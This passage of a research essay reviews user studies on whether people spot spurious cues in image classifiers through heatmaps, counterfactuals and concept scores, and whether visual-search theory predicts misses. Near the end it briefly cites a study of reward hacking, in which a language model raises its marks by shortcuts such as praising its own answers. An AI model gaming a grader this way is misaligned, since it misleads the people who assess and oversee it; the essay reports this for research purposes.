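If the faulty network's heatmap highlights both the tag and some of the bones, the heatmap may be wrong, or the network may use both. A high spurious score shows that adding the tag changes the network's answer, but not that the network ignores everything else. Zhou and colleagues raised this objection to an earlier experiment of the same type, in which networks were supposed to depend on the background of a photograph. They found that a network could do well with the background alone or with the animal alone, so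 the correct heatmap was unknown.

Their random labels avoid this problem, because only the planted cue predicts them. They used photographs of easily confused pairs of bird species and planted one of five cues in every image with one label: blurring, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, pixel noise or a watermark. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 classified more than 95% of new images correctly, so these 70 must have relied almost entirely on the cue.

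They then calculated how much of each heatmap fell in the region R that the change could affect:

share(R) = (sum of |sᵢ| over the pixels in R) / (sum of |sᵢ| over all pixels)

Here sᵢ is the heatmap's score for pixel i. For these networks the share should be close to 1, however small the region is. If a heatmap scored every pixel equally, the share would equal the fraction of the image that the region covers.

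None of the five attribution methods consistently scored close to 1. The best was SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the parts of the image according to what each part adds in various combinations. On average, it put 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image, so a pixel inside the region received about (0.69/0.40) / (0.31/0.60) ≈ 3.3 times as much as a pixel outside it. SHAP therefore favoured the right regions, but nearly a third of its attribution fell on parts of the image that the network barely used. Someone could read this heatmap correctly and still wrongly conclude that the network was partly recognising the bird.

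SHAP's performance also depended heavily on the type of change, which is a problem for an evaluator who doesn't know what type to expect. Zhou and colleagues varied how visible each change was, for example by altering the watermark's font size. The only consistent trend was that SHAP gave more attribution to more visible watermarks. Evaluators most need help with the cues that are hardest to see, and no method reliably highlighted those.

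The methods were also often better at highlighting a watermark when it was present than the place where it was missing. The image and the heatmap therefore give an evaluator little help in discovering that a network relies on a watermark's absence.

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a patch added to the training images, and it often misclassified sheep without the patch as cows. A heatmap of one of these misclassified test images can't reveal the patch, because the image doesn't contain it. Attributing the network's answer to pixels in the training images did reveal the patch, which received more attribution as the network relied on it more.

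Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before trusting it, by training a network that is guaranteed to use a known cue and checking whether the method highlights that cue. Researchers who study evaluators could use the same procedure to select heatmaps that do highlight the cue. If people still missed it, the problem would be how they read the heatmaps.

### Did people reject the faulty networks?

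Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people to assess networks that classified dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, while 52 had no familiarity with machine learning. The researchers told only some of them that the network might rely on spurious signals. Participants saw the network's predictions, either alone or with one of three types of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the network for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

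| What people saw | Not told: normal network | Not told: faulty network | Told: normal network | Told: faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who had not been told about spurious signals gave the faulty networks a median rating of 3, whichever type of explanation they saw. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations led these people to reject the networks conclusively. Among people who had been told, only those shown concept scores gave a median rating below the midpoint.

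The explanations lowered uninformed people's median rating of the faulty networks from 4 to 3, a statistically significant drop for all three types of explanation. But people who saw influential training images were just as doubtful about the normal networks, so only heatmaps and concept scores produced a lower median for the faulty networks than for the normal ones. A rating of 3 might prompt an organisation to investigate further, but it wouldn't stop a deployment by itself.

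Warning people about spurious signals may have made them more cautious without helping them tell faulty networks from normal ones. With concept scores, the warning lowered the median by one point for both, so the gap between them stayed the same. With heatmaps, the warning changed neither median. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a shift in criterion than a gain in sensitivity, though medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to confirm this.

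The published medians combine the three cues, so we can't tell from them whether people noticed stripes more often than blur. A low rating also doesn't show that someone found the cue, since people may distrust a network for other reasons.

### Asking people which attributes a network uses

People's ratings of whether to deploy a network also depend on how they judge a cue once they have found it. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) found that people considered a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. The researchers therefore asked participants more directly which attributes were relevant to the network.

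They used computer-generated pictures of two imaginary animals, called Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. A Peeky has one pair of legs moved in towards the middle of its body, and a Stretchy has the same pair moved outwards. Other attributes, such as the animal's colour, the shape of its blocks and the background colour, can vary independently. Participants have never seen these animals, so they have no expectations about how a network should recognise them.

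*Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) had introduced the pictures with a small study. Thirty people looked at 150 images arranged in five columns, from those the network confidently placed in one class to those it confidently placed in the other. They then rated the plausibility of several statements about what the network used. Most people (83%) identified the position of the limbs, but only 47% identified the animal's rotation and 43% its colour, although the network used all three. Between 83% and 90% correctly rejected two attributes that didn't matter.

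The 2022 work used a new network. The legs, colour and block shape were relevant to its output, and the background and posture were not. Participants labelled each of the five attributes relevant or irrelevant, so guessing would get 50% right on average, and they justified their answers in writing. In the first of two studies, everyone saw a grid of 50 images sorted in the same way. In the main study, Sixt and colleagues randomly assigned people to the grid or to one of two types of explanation.

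One was a set of counterfactual explanations. The network turned each image x into a list of numbers z = φ(x) and then computed a score,

f(x) = w · z + b

where w holds the weight of each number. A positive score might mean Stretchy and a negative one Peeky. The fastest way to change the score is to move z in the direction of w. Because this type of network can also be run backwards, the result can be turned into a picture:

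x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

The score changes by α(w · w), so α sets the size of the change. Participants saw rows of pictures in which an animal gradually became more like a Peeky or a Stretchy.

The other type of explanation used concepts that software had found in the network's internal activity. Each concept came with example images that had the corresponding regions highlighted. The table shows the percentage of people who judged each attribute correctly, excluding those whose written answers showed that they had misunderstood the task.

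| Attribute | First study: grid (43 people) | Main study: grid (71) | Main study: counterfactuals (62) | Main study: concepts (59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 86% | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Colour (relevant) | 49% | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 74% | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 86% | 96% | 79% | 19% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 72% | 70% | 71% | 32% |

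Counterfactuals helped people identify the legs and the colour but made them worse at rejecting the background. Overall accuracy was 84.5% with counterfactuals and 80.8% with the grid, not a significant difference. Sixt and colleagues had planned the overall comparison in advance but not the comparisons for individual attributes, so the results for colour and background are less certain.

The counterfactuals also changed the background slightly. Sixt and colleagues measured the changes with a second network and found that leg position shifted by an average of 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, colour by 0.44 and the background by only 0.045. Even so, 21 people mentioned seeing the background change, and 12 of them thought the background was relevant. Another 29 saw no change and correctly called the background irrelevant. Noticing the change was a disadvantage because it was a side effect of the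 explanation.

Signal detection theory can help separate two effects of counterfactuals: making people better at telling relevant attributes from irrelevant ones, and making them more willing to call any attribute relevant. For a rough calculation, we can treat each group as one observer and count "relevant" answers as hits for colour and as false alarms for the background. Sensitivity (d′) is then about 2.0 with the grid and 1.7 with counterfactuals, while the criterion falls from 0.75 to about −0.06. On this measure, people only said "relevant" more often. But if we use posture for the false alarms, sensitivity rises from about 0.8 to 1.5, because people identified colour as relevant more often with counterfactuals and were wrong about posture equally often. Counterfactuals may therefore help people discriminate as long as they don't change the irrelevant attributes.

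Concept explanations did worse than guessing on every attribute. Many people expected a relevant attribute to be highlighted completely and by itself. One complained that every image had at least the entire animal highlighted, and said that if leg position mattered, only the legs and part of the spine should have been. Others saw the animal highlighted but couldn't tell whether its colour, shape or rotation was the reason, since all three occupy the same region.

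All these participants knew which five attributes to consider, much as the radiologists with a checklist knew to look for a breast mass. The engineer has no such list, so her chance of discovering a cue like the colour in these pictures is probably lower than the table suggests.

### Why people missed the colour

About half of the people in the first Two4Two study of 2022 thought the colour of the whole animal was irrelevant, even though it is hard to overlook and people in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments easily learned to use overall colour.

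The difference lies in how colour predicted the class. In Malhotra and colleagues' task, every object in a category had the same colour. Sixt and colleagues made colour informative mainly for animals whose legs were in an ambiguous position. Among these, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue. When the legs clearly identified the animal, either kind could be any colour, so the grid contained plenty of exceptions to the colour pattern.

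Many participants expected a rule without exceptions. One rejected colour because "there are blue stretchy and also blue peeky animals". This person had noticed the colours and compared them across the two classes, but drew the wrong conclusion. Most people who reasoned this way failed to identify the colour bias. Others accepted that a colour could be more common in one class without being exclusive to it, which helped them make sense of the exceptions.

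Suppose someone expects a cue to hold without exception, and so drops a hypothesis at the first image that contradicts it. If the cue agrees with the class in a proportion p of the images, the chance that the hypothesis survives n images is pⁿ. With an invented p of 0.95 and the 50 images in the grid, that chance is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08, so this person would have about a 92% chance of rejecting a cue that was right 95% of the time.

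Real spurious cues usually have exceptions too. The side markers that misled DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 networks were more common on positive X-rays but also appeared on negative ones. The hospital tag is unusually simple because it had no exceptions in the training data.

The network's reliance on colour was also fairly weak. Changing only an animal's colour flipped 7.1% of answers, compared with 41.7% for leg position and 2.6% for the background. Sixt and colleagues counted colour as relevant because it pushed the score in a consistent direction. A straight line relating the change in colour to the change in score accounted for 75% of the variation, compared with less than 1% for the background. People who called colour irrelevant were wrong, but the effect they missed was much subtler than that of a tag that flips more than 85% of answers.

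So participants failed with colour mostly because they did not link it to the network's output, and a search slope would not have predicted that. Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change for biases that are more or less conspicuous. They did not vary how conspicuous a cue was while keeping its predictive value the same, which would be the most direct test of whether search measurements improve predictions of which cues evaluators miss.

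### How people read heatmaps

Müller (2024) is less pessimistic about heatmaps than Adebayo and colleagues. Her review of 68 user studies of heatmaps for images, *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, found the most consistent benefits in tasks that required people to detect a bug or a bias. She counts the study by Adebayo and colleagues as a success because people with heatmaps were less likely to recommend a faulty network, although she notes that they didn't fully reject it. She also counts as successes the experiments by Colin and colleagues in which heatmaps helped people predict a biased network's answers.

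Across all tasks, 47 studies compared heatmaps with no explanation. In at least one condition, 55% of them reported a benefit, 30% reported harm and 70% reported no effect. These percentages overlap because a single study could report all three. Müller applied no quality threshold, and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance.

Only three of the studies asked people directly whether a network relied on an artefact. In one, people did no better than chance with integrated gradients, but another attribution method helped. Heatmaps also helped people more when the task was to confirm that a network relied on an artefact than when it was to rule this out, which is consistent with the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues measured. Another study found that people couldn't always tell from heatmaps whether a network was using a picture's content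 or the caption printed on it.

Müller describes several habits that could lead an evaluator to misread a heatmap:

- People tend to infer that an answer is correct when the heatmap highlights something informative.
- They tend to assume that the features highlighted for correct answers are relevant and those highlighted for wrong answers are not. A spurious cue often produces correct answers, so this habit would protect it.
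- Developers who found an apparent problem in a few examples sometimes stopped looking for others, much like radiologists who miss a second abnormality after finding the first.

The quality of the heatmaps made surprisingly little difference. In one study, people estimated the ages of faces equally well with normal and distorted heatmaps. Müller suspects that heatmaps were irrelevant to many of the tasks. They helped most when people only needed to know which part of the image the network used, and less when people also needed to know what it used there. Adding information of the second kind, such as similar images or concept scores, improved on heatmaps alone in every study that tried it. By this reasoning, heatmaps should expose a tag better than they expose a colour or a blur. But *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that people were worse at predicting a classifier's decisions with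 uninformative heatmaps than with no explanation at all.

How a heatmap is drawn also affects how people judge it. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) asked 90 people whether heatmaps matched an object in a photograph. In each of 60 trials, participants saw nine versions of the same map, drawn with different settings, and selected all those they thought captured the object faithfully. They accepted an average of 3.6 versions when the highlighted area extended beyond the object and 2.4 when it covered too little of it.

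This leniency could hide a spurious cue. If a network uses both a dog and the background behind it, the heatmap may cover the dog and extend past its edges. An evaluator who checks only whether the heatmap covers the dog might accept it and attribute the extra area to imprecision. In some cases, people also seemed to disregard the dimmer parts of a heatmap, where a weakly used cue would appear. However, Zhao and colleagues found that people were less accepting when the highlighting was scattered in a complex pattern. Their participants knew which object to consider and weren't looking for faults, so someone who suspects a problem may read the same heatmap more critically.

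### What newer studies add

Recent user studies haven't resolved the disagreement, because they measured other things. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) had 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rate whether heatmaps gave them enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted it. These ratings can't show whether anyone would discover a cue, and Müller found that heatmaps often increase trust without improving performance. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) had 200 people try to work out from a heatmap which object in a photograph it was meant to explain. This tests whether people can read a heatmap, but every correct answer was an ordinary object in plain view, so it doesn't test whether they would discover a cue nobody had told them about.

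The user study in *DEXTER* (2025) comes closer. It used written reports about a classifier trained with and without a gender bias. One hundred online workers rated how far each report reflected the presence or absence of bias. Written reports might help with cues such as blur, because they can name a property that a heatmap can only point to. But these workers knew they were looking for bias, so they were more like Adebayo and colleagues' informed participants than the engineer.

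Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about whether such explanations are worth having in medicine. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) sets out the critics' case, including the charge that explanations can themselves be biased and so make a model's biases harder to detect. The false alarms and the shifting backgrounds in the counterfactuals show how an explanation can mislead a careful reader.

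Another approach is to automate some of the linking. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) extract the parts of recordings that explain a classifier's decisions, use AI models to describe each part in words, and have a language model pick out the descriptions that recur. On datasets whose correlations they controlled, this method revealed that a classifier used laughter to predict applause. Nobody has to suspect laughter beforehand or remember it from one recording to the next. A person still has to decide whether laughter is an acceptable reason to predict applause, and the method can only report cues that the AI models can recognize and describe.

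## Can search research predict which reliances will be missed?

To test this, researchers would have to measure how hard various cues are to find, train models to rely on them, and see which reliances evaluators miss. No one appears to have published such a study. Zhao and colleagues note that most experiments on visual explanations keep the display fixed and examine how well people reason about the model's predictions, so perception has been studied less.

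Some researchers have adjusted how noticeable their cues are, but they measured noticeability by counting the evaluators who noticed them. Schuessler and colleagues concluded that the colour and rotation of their computer-generated animals were suitably subtle because only about half of the participants identified them. Researchers can use that result to plan another experiment with the same pictures, but not to predict which cues people will miss in new ones.

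### Learning to predict a classifier

The closest evidence is from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), in which Colin, Fel and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help people learn to predict a network's answers. They collected data from 1,150 online workers and analysed the 723 who passed a practice round, a quiz and later attention checks.

Each participant completed three sessions. In each session, they studied five images along with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Most groups also saw heatmaps while studying, but no one saw them during the test, because a heatmap might give the answer away. Colin and colleagues measured how useful a type of heatmap was with a ratio, averaged over the sessions:

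utility = accuracy of people who studied with heatmaps / accuracy of people who studied without them

A utility of 1 means that the heatmaps made no difference. There were three tasks:

- In the first, a network that was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves had learned to use the background, such as snow or grass.
- In the second, a network distinguished the leaves of two plant families with similar outlines, apparently by their veins or edges.
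- In the third, a network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and people had to work out when it would go wrong.

In the two animal tasks, the network misclassified half of the images, so someone who simply named the animal would score 50%. The table gives average accuracy over the three sessions. It also gives a similarity score, explained below, for the regions that the heatmaps highlighted in the two classes.

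| Task | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with the most useful heatmaps | Methods that helped significantly | Similarity of highlighted regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62% | 82% | 3 of 6 | 0.24–0.31 |
| Leaf family | 75% | 85% | 3 of 6 | 0.28–0.44 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 60% | 60% | 0 of 6 | 0.38–0.41 |

The first task is the closest to the engineer's. Snow can cover much of a picture and is easy to see, yet people without heatmaps predicted only 63% of the network's answers in the last session, after studying 15 images. People who had studied with Grad-CAM, a method that produces coarse heatmaps, predicted 84%. Colin and colleagues didn't ask anyone to name the cue, so some people may have noticed the snow without connecting it to the network's answers.

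Another group saw maps of the most conspicuous parts of each image, which a model of human attention produced without any information from the network. These maps had a utility of 0.95 for the huskies and wolves, 1.02 for the leaves and 0.94 for the foxes. Drawing people's attention to what stands out in an image evidently doesn't help them discover what a network uses.

### Why the heatmaps didn't help with the foxes

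Colin and colleagues considered three explanations. The first was that the fox heatmaps were unfaithful, meaning they highlighted pixels the network didn't depend on. A standard test of faithfulness removes the highlighted pixels, starting with the most important, and measures how far the network's score for the class drops. The fox heatmaps did not do particularly badly on this test. Across the tasks, more faithful heatmaps were no more useful, and if anything slightly less so. Two other measures of faithfulness did not predict usefulness any better.

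The second explanation was that the heatmaps were too complex. Colin and colleagues estimated complexity from how well each heatmap compressed as a JPEG. Simpler heatmaps were more useful for the huskies and wolves, but complexity didn't explain the failure with the foxes.

The third was that a heatmap shows which parts of an image influence the network, but not what about those parts matters. If the heatmaps highlight the ears of both kinds of fox, people still have to work out which feature of the ears is important. Colin and colleagues expected this to be hardest when the highlighted regions look alike in the two classes. They measured the similarity of the regions with LPIPS, a formula that compares image patches using a trained network's features and approximates human judgements of similarity. The fox regions were generally the most alike, and similarity was strongly related to usefulness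 across all the methods and tasks.

For the huskies and wolves, the usefulness of the six methods fell as their similarity rose, apart from a tie at the bottom. The pattern is much weaker for the leaves. Integrated gradients had a similarity of 0.411, higher than any score for the foxes, but still helped people significantly. Another method, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, had the lowest similarity for the leaves and didn't help significantly. These exceptions are evidence against a fixed similarity threshold above which heatmaps stop being useful.

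The correlation uses 18 combinations of task and method but only three tasks, which differed in the subject of the images, the network and the type of cue. Anything else peculiar to the fox task could produce the same pattern. Colin and colleagues also proposed this explanation after they knew which heatmaps had helped. To confirm it, someone would need to calculate similarity for new tasks first and then see whether it predicts the results.

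Their finding resembles Duncan and Humphreys' rule that search gets harder as the target becomes more similar to the distractors, but someone looking at a highlighted ear has already found the right place. The similarity score relates to how hard it is then to tell the two classes apart, so it has more to do with linking the cue to the answer than with attending to the cue.

The type of heatmap mattered too. The simple gradient method was among the least useful for the huskies and wolves but among the most useful for the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that the gradient method breaks up a large region, such as a background, into scattered specks, while Grad-CAM is too coarse to pick out the veins of a leaf. So a prediction about what evaluators will miss has to account for the heatmap as well as the original image.

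### Predicting whether people can see a difference

Different tools could predict success at different steps. To predict whether people will see a cue, a researcher could compare an image with the cue to the same image without it, using LPIPS as a rough measure of how visible the difference is. For outlines, the ShapeComp model predicts how similar people will find two shapes, using more than 100 measurements of each. *Human shape perception spontaneously discovers the biological origin* describes how ShapeComp's developers used it to study the way people sort unfamiliar objects.

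According to *A Three-Feature Model to Predict Colour Change Blindness*, people can take more than a minute to notice a large change in an object's colour between two images, even when they are looking straight at the object. The paper uses data from 66 people in New Zealand and Norway to predict such failures from simple properties of the image and the observer's experience. Spotting these changes is similar to what an evaluator does with a counterfactual explanation, since she has to compare an image with an altered version of it. The paper is less relevant to the engineer with the tagged X-rays, who has no untagged copies.

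### Predicting search times from contrast

For attending, the most precise predictions come from Target Contrast Signal Theory. It applies when the distractors look very different from the target, so that people can reject them all at once using peripheral vision. In a display with N identical distractors,

response time = a + D ln(N + 1)

where a is the response time when the target is alone and D is the logarithmic slope, in milliseconds. Each extra distractor adds less time than the one before. If D is 30 ms, going from 1 distractor to 3 adds about 21 ms, and so does going from 15 to 31.

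The logarithm arises because people can't respond until they have rejected the last distractor. Suppose the time to reject each one varies randomly around an average of m. In the simplest case, with exponentially distributed times, the last of N rejections comes after an average of

m (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

which grows roughly like m ln N.

The slope D depends on how strongly the distractors contrast with the target: D = θ/C, where C is the contrast and θ is a constant. Buetti, Xu and Lleras (2019), in *Predicting how color and shape combine in the human visual system*, investigated what happens when distractors differ from the target in both respects. The results fitted a rule in which the contrasts simply add up, so that

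1/D(both) = 1/D(colour) + 1/D(shape)

For example, D was 76.8 ms for a cyan semicircle among blue semicircles, and 62.1 ms for a grey semicircle among grey circles. From these two values, the rule predicts a D of 34.3 ms for a cyan semicircle among blue circles, and the measured value was 31.2 ms.

Across six experiments with new participants, the predictions accounted for 93.3% of the variation in 90 average response times, with a typical error of 13 ms. Buetti and colleagues found the rule only after analysing their first experiments, but then repeated the procedure with a different target.

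An X-ray usually has several kinds of marking on it. For two kinds of distractor, where the second is more similar to the target, the theory gives

response time = a + β [D₁ ln(N₁ + N₂ + 1) + (D₂ − D₁) ln(N₂ + 1)]

Here N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of each kind of distractor, D₁ and D₂ are their slopes, and β accounts for how the items affect one another. Every distractor contributes to the first term, and the more similar ones add more time. According to Buetti and colleagues, the general version of this equation accounted for 89.9% of the variation across 45 mixed displays of simple shapes, and for 96.8% in a study with pictures of real objects.

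A researcher could use these equations to predict how quickly someone would find a hospital tag among dates and side markers. But C is the contrast between each item and the target the person has in mind, not between the item and its surroundings. The engineer has no target in mind, so the theory doesn't define C for her.

The theory also predicts response times rather than misses. Buetti and colleagues analysed only correct answers and excluded participants whose accuracy was 90% or less. When distractors resemble the target more closely, people have to check some of them individually, and the equations above no longer cover the whole search.

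### Predicting search times from pixels

Someone using Target Contrast Signal Theory has to specify the items and measure a slope for each kind of distractor, but other models work directly from the image. In *Modeling Human Visual Search Performance on Realistic Webpages*, Yuan and Li (2020) trained a network to predict how long people would take to find a particular link, button or picture on a web page. They used 28,581 searches by 1,887 people and tested the network on people whose searches were not in the training data.

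The network accounted for 28.8% of the variation in search times across these people. That is only slightly more than the 26.7% accounted for by a linear model that had no access to the pixels and used only the target's position, size and type and the number of items on the page. The target's vertical position alone accounted for 22.9%, probably because people started at the top of the page. Each search time was a single measurement from one person, so much of the remaining variation may be noise that no model could predict.

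Yuan and Li also discarded searches that lasted more than ten seconds or in which people clicked on the wrong thing. These may be the most interesting cases for predicting what evaluators miss. People who clicked on the wrong thing had been looking for significantly smaller targets, so target size would be an obvious predictor to try first.

Vision-language models might provide another way to estimate search difficulty. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) tests them on the classic tasks. Every model found a red T among black Ts almost perfectly. When the distractors were red Ls and black Ts, accuracy fell as the number of letters increased, steeply for GPT-4o and o4-mini but only gently for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking. The second task is harder for both people and models, but how much harder depends on the model. A researcher would therefore have to calibrate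 a model against people before using it to predict human search slopes.

### Predicting whether people can make the link

Interpretability researchers have developed a task that resembles linking. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), people saw 18 images that strongly activate one unit of a network, then chose which of two new images activates the unit more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. To do better, people had to work out what the 18 images have in common and recognise it in a new one.

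*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) replaced human participants with a score based on LPIPS. The score matched people's performance for a network's early layers but was less accurate for later ones, which tend to respond to more complex properties. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes other automatic measures, such as how clearly a set of images shares a theme. These measures often did better than the human participants, although online workers may have hurried.

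*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six vision models and found that people understood a model's features better when the model grouped images into the same broad categories as people do. Agreement with people about fine visual detail did not have this effect, so fine visual similarity may not be the best basis for predicting which reliances will be missed. The evidence is tentative because it covers only six models, but it suggests that people link a cue to an answer more easily if they already have a category for it. For example, "snow" would be easier than "slightly less sharp than usual".

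In all this work, people see examples chosen to illustrate a single feature. The engineer would have to find the relevant X-rays herself, so these measures probably overestimate her chance of making the link.

### From search times to missed cues

To turn a search rate into a miss rate, we also need to know how long the evaluator looks and whether she would recognise the cue as worth attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an X-ray contains 200 items, including the tag, and that the engineer checks one every 50 ms, in random order and without repeats. In 3 seconds she checks 60 items, so her chance of reaching the tag is 60/200, or 30%.

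If she is looking for the tag and views ten tagged X-rays, her chance of finding it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.30)¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

Now suppose that nobody has told her about the tag, and that it strikes her as odd on only 5% of the occasions when she attends to it. Her chance of noticing it on any one X-ray is 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015, and over ten X-rays it is

1 − (1 − 0.015)¹⁰ ≈ 0.14

Her search rate is the same in both cases, but her chance of missing the tag rises from 3% to 86%.

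Even if the tag popped out, she would probably miss it. If she attended to it on every X-ray but found it odd only 5% of the time, her chance of noticing it over ten X-rays would be 40%. Her chance would be higher, at 46%, if she attended to it on only 30% of the X-rays but found it odd 20% of those times. A search slope doesn't measure how often an unfamiliar cue will seem odd, so researchers would have to measure that separately.

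The calculation also assumes that each X-ray gives her a fresh chance, which is doubtful. If she dismisses the tag as an ordinary marking on the first X-ray, she will probably dismiss it on the tenth too. In the extreme case, 5% of engineers would always find the tag odd and the other 95% never would. The chance that an engineer notices it over ten X-rays would then be 0.05 × 0.97, or about 5%. Showing more X-rays wouldn't help the other 95%.

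The 14% is only the chance of noticing the tag once, and she would probably have to notice it at least twice to connect it with the answer "pre-puberty". If she notices each tag independently of the others, the chance of that is about 1%, although noticing one might well prompt her to look for more.

### Predictions and results

Existing experiments allow a rough comparison between search research and what evaluators noticed. Adebayo and colleagues planted the tag, the stripes and the blur. The animals come from Sixt and colleagues' experiments, and those results are for people who saw a grid of images without explanations. The other two cues come from Malhotra and colleagues, whose participants were learning to classify objects rather than evaluating a model.

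| Cue | Prediction from search research | Result | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital tag | Noticeable if large or bright, since letters don't guide attention | Heatmaps of tagged X-rays highlighted it, but there are no separate results for people | Unknown |
| Stripes | The most noticeable of the three planted cues | Concept scores revealed them when researchers supplied examples, but there are no separate results for people | Unknown |
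| Background blur | The least noticeable of the three | Heatmaps and concept scores mostly failed, but there are no separate results for people | Unknown |
| Colour of a whole animal | Very noticeable | 49% and 59% correct in two studies (chance 50%) | No |
| Shape of an animal's blocks | Less noticeable than colour | 74% and 93% correct in the same studies | No |
| Colour of one segment of an object | Fairly hard to notice among segments in other colours | 21.5% accuracy (chance 20%), and still at chance when people knew the cue | Partly |
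| Colour of a whole object | Very noticeable | 98.7% accuracy | Yes |

Anyone who makes these predictions now already knows the results, so even a perfect match would be weak evidence. The predictions also rely on a list of guiding attributes, because nobody measured search slopes for these images.

In the first three rows, the methods had the most trouble with the cue that should be hardest to notice. These results come from calculations rather than tests of human attention, so they don't show that search research can predict which reliances people will miss.

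The animals provide the clearest test. People were better at identifying the blocks as a cue than the colour, the opposite of what search research predicts. The network's reliance doesn't explain this either, since changing the blocks flipped only 3.9% of its answers, just over half as many as changing the colour.

The reason seems to be how the cues were distributed across the grid. Most animals that were clearly Peekies had cube-like blocks, and most that were clearly Stretchies had rounder ones, so anyone who compared the two ends of the grid could see the difference. Colour was informative mainly for the ambiguous animals, but many participants focused on the "very certain" columns, where colour probably varied almost at random.

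Search research correctly predicts that segment colour is difficult, but people who knew the cue still didn't learn to use it, so finding the segment can't have been the main problem. The colour of a whole object was easy both to see and to link to a category, so success with that cue doesn't show whether ease of seeing or ease of linking mattered.

Search difficulty is therefore a poor guide to whether people will discover an obvious cue. It may better predict which cues people will miss, because someone who never attends to a cue can't link it to anything. This hasn't been tested directly, since none of these experiments compared how often evaluators missed easy-to-find and hard-to-find cues that were otherwise equivalent.

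### A decisive test

A proper test would need many cues, perhaps 40, planted in the same set of photographs. They should include patches of colour, stripes, tags, blurs and changes in brightness, at different sizes and strengths. One group of people would search for each cue, knowing what it was. Because a photograph has no obvious number of items, each page could show 4, 8, 16 or 32 photographs, only one of which contains the cue. The search slope would then be the extra search time for each added photograph. A second group would see pairs of images and say which one had the cue, to check that people can see it at all. A third group would describe anything odd about the images without being told the cue. Their answers would provide the figure that the example above set at 5%.

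The researchers would then train networks to rely on each cue to the same degree. It would be better to keep the correct labels, plant each cue in one class, and train several networks for each cue than to use Zhou and colleagues' random labels. Random labels would guarantee reliance, but the answers would be unrelated to the photographs' content, and evaluators would immediately suspect a fault. The researchers could then keep only networks with a spurious score between, say, 0.90 and 0.95. The cue should also accompany the same answer in the same proportion of the images that evaluators see. Otherwise, the cue could be easy to see but the pattern hard to see, as with the animals' colour.

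The researchers would publish a predicted miss rate for every cue before any evaluator saw the networks. New participants would then examine the images and the networks' answers, and describe in their own words what each network was using. After that, they would choose from a list of possible cues and say whether they would deploy the network. Comparing their answers would help show whether they had failed to notice the cue, to link it to the network's answers or to consider it a problem. Some participants should see normal networks with the same images, because people who blame every visible tag would otherwise score well.

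There would be little reason to run search experiments unless search slopes predicted misses better than simpler measures do. Yuan and Li's results suggest that a cue's size and position could be hard to improve on as predictors. Another simple measure is a visibility rating from people who already know the cue. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collected such ratings for learned shortcuts that raise a language model's marks, such as praising its own answers. Five of the paper's authors rated the visibility of a known shortcut in 120 responses on a three-point scale, and the paper reports that their judgements were reliable.

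The number of cues matters more than the number of participants. With 40 cues, if slopes and miss rates were unrelated, the correlation between them would fall between about −0.31 and 0.31 in 95% of experiments. With six cues, the range would be about −0.81 to 0.81, so even a strong correlation could easily be due to chance. Thirty evaluators per cue would be enough to estimate a miss rate of 50% to within about 18 percentage points. For 40 cues, that makes 1,200 evaluators, not many more than Colin and colleagues recruited. They paid each person $1.40 for a task of five to eight minutes. At that rate, the evaluators would cost $1,680, and the search experiments, the normal networks and a longer task would add to this.

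A second version could also vary how consistently each cue accompanies the network's answer. Some evaluators would see the two together in all of the displayed images, and others in only 75% of them. If search slopes predicted misses only when the pattern had no exceptions, they would be of limited use for real spurious cues, which usually have exceptions. The researchers should also repeat the test with radiologists and medical images, because people who have learned to ignore side markers may miss different cues than online workers do.

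## Does any of this carry over to text and to model reasoning?

Evaluators now spend much of their time checking summaries, computer code and the reasoning that language models write before answering. There is no agreed list of guiding attributes for text, as there is for images. The cue a model relies on may be a common word, the phrasing of a question or the position of an answer in a list. Few of these look distinctive enough to attract attention.

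### Reading and visual search

Looking for a name in a list is a visual search. Vibert, Braasch and colleagues explain in *Adolescents’ Developing Sensitivity to Orthographic and Semantic Cues During Visual Search* (2019) that a word pops out only if it has a distinctive font or colour, so people usually have to check one word after another. In the studies of adults they review, words spelled like the target drew people's eyes and took longer to reject. Words with a related meaning also drew their eyes, but people rejected them quickly. Duncan and Humphreys' rule that distractors similar to the target make search harder therefore seems to hold for words too.

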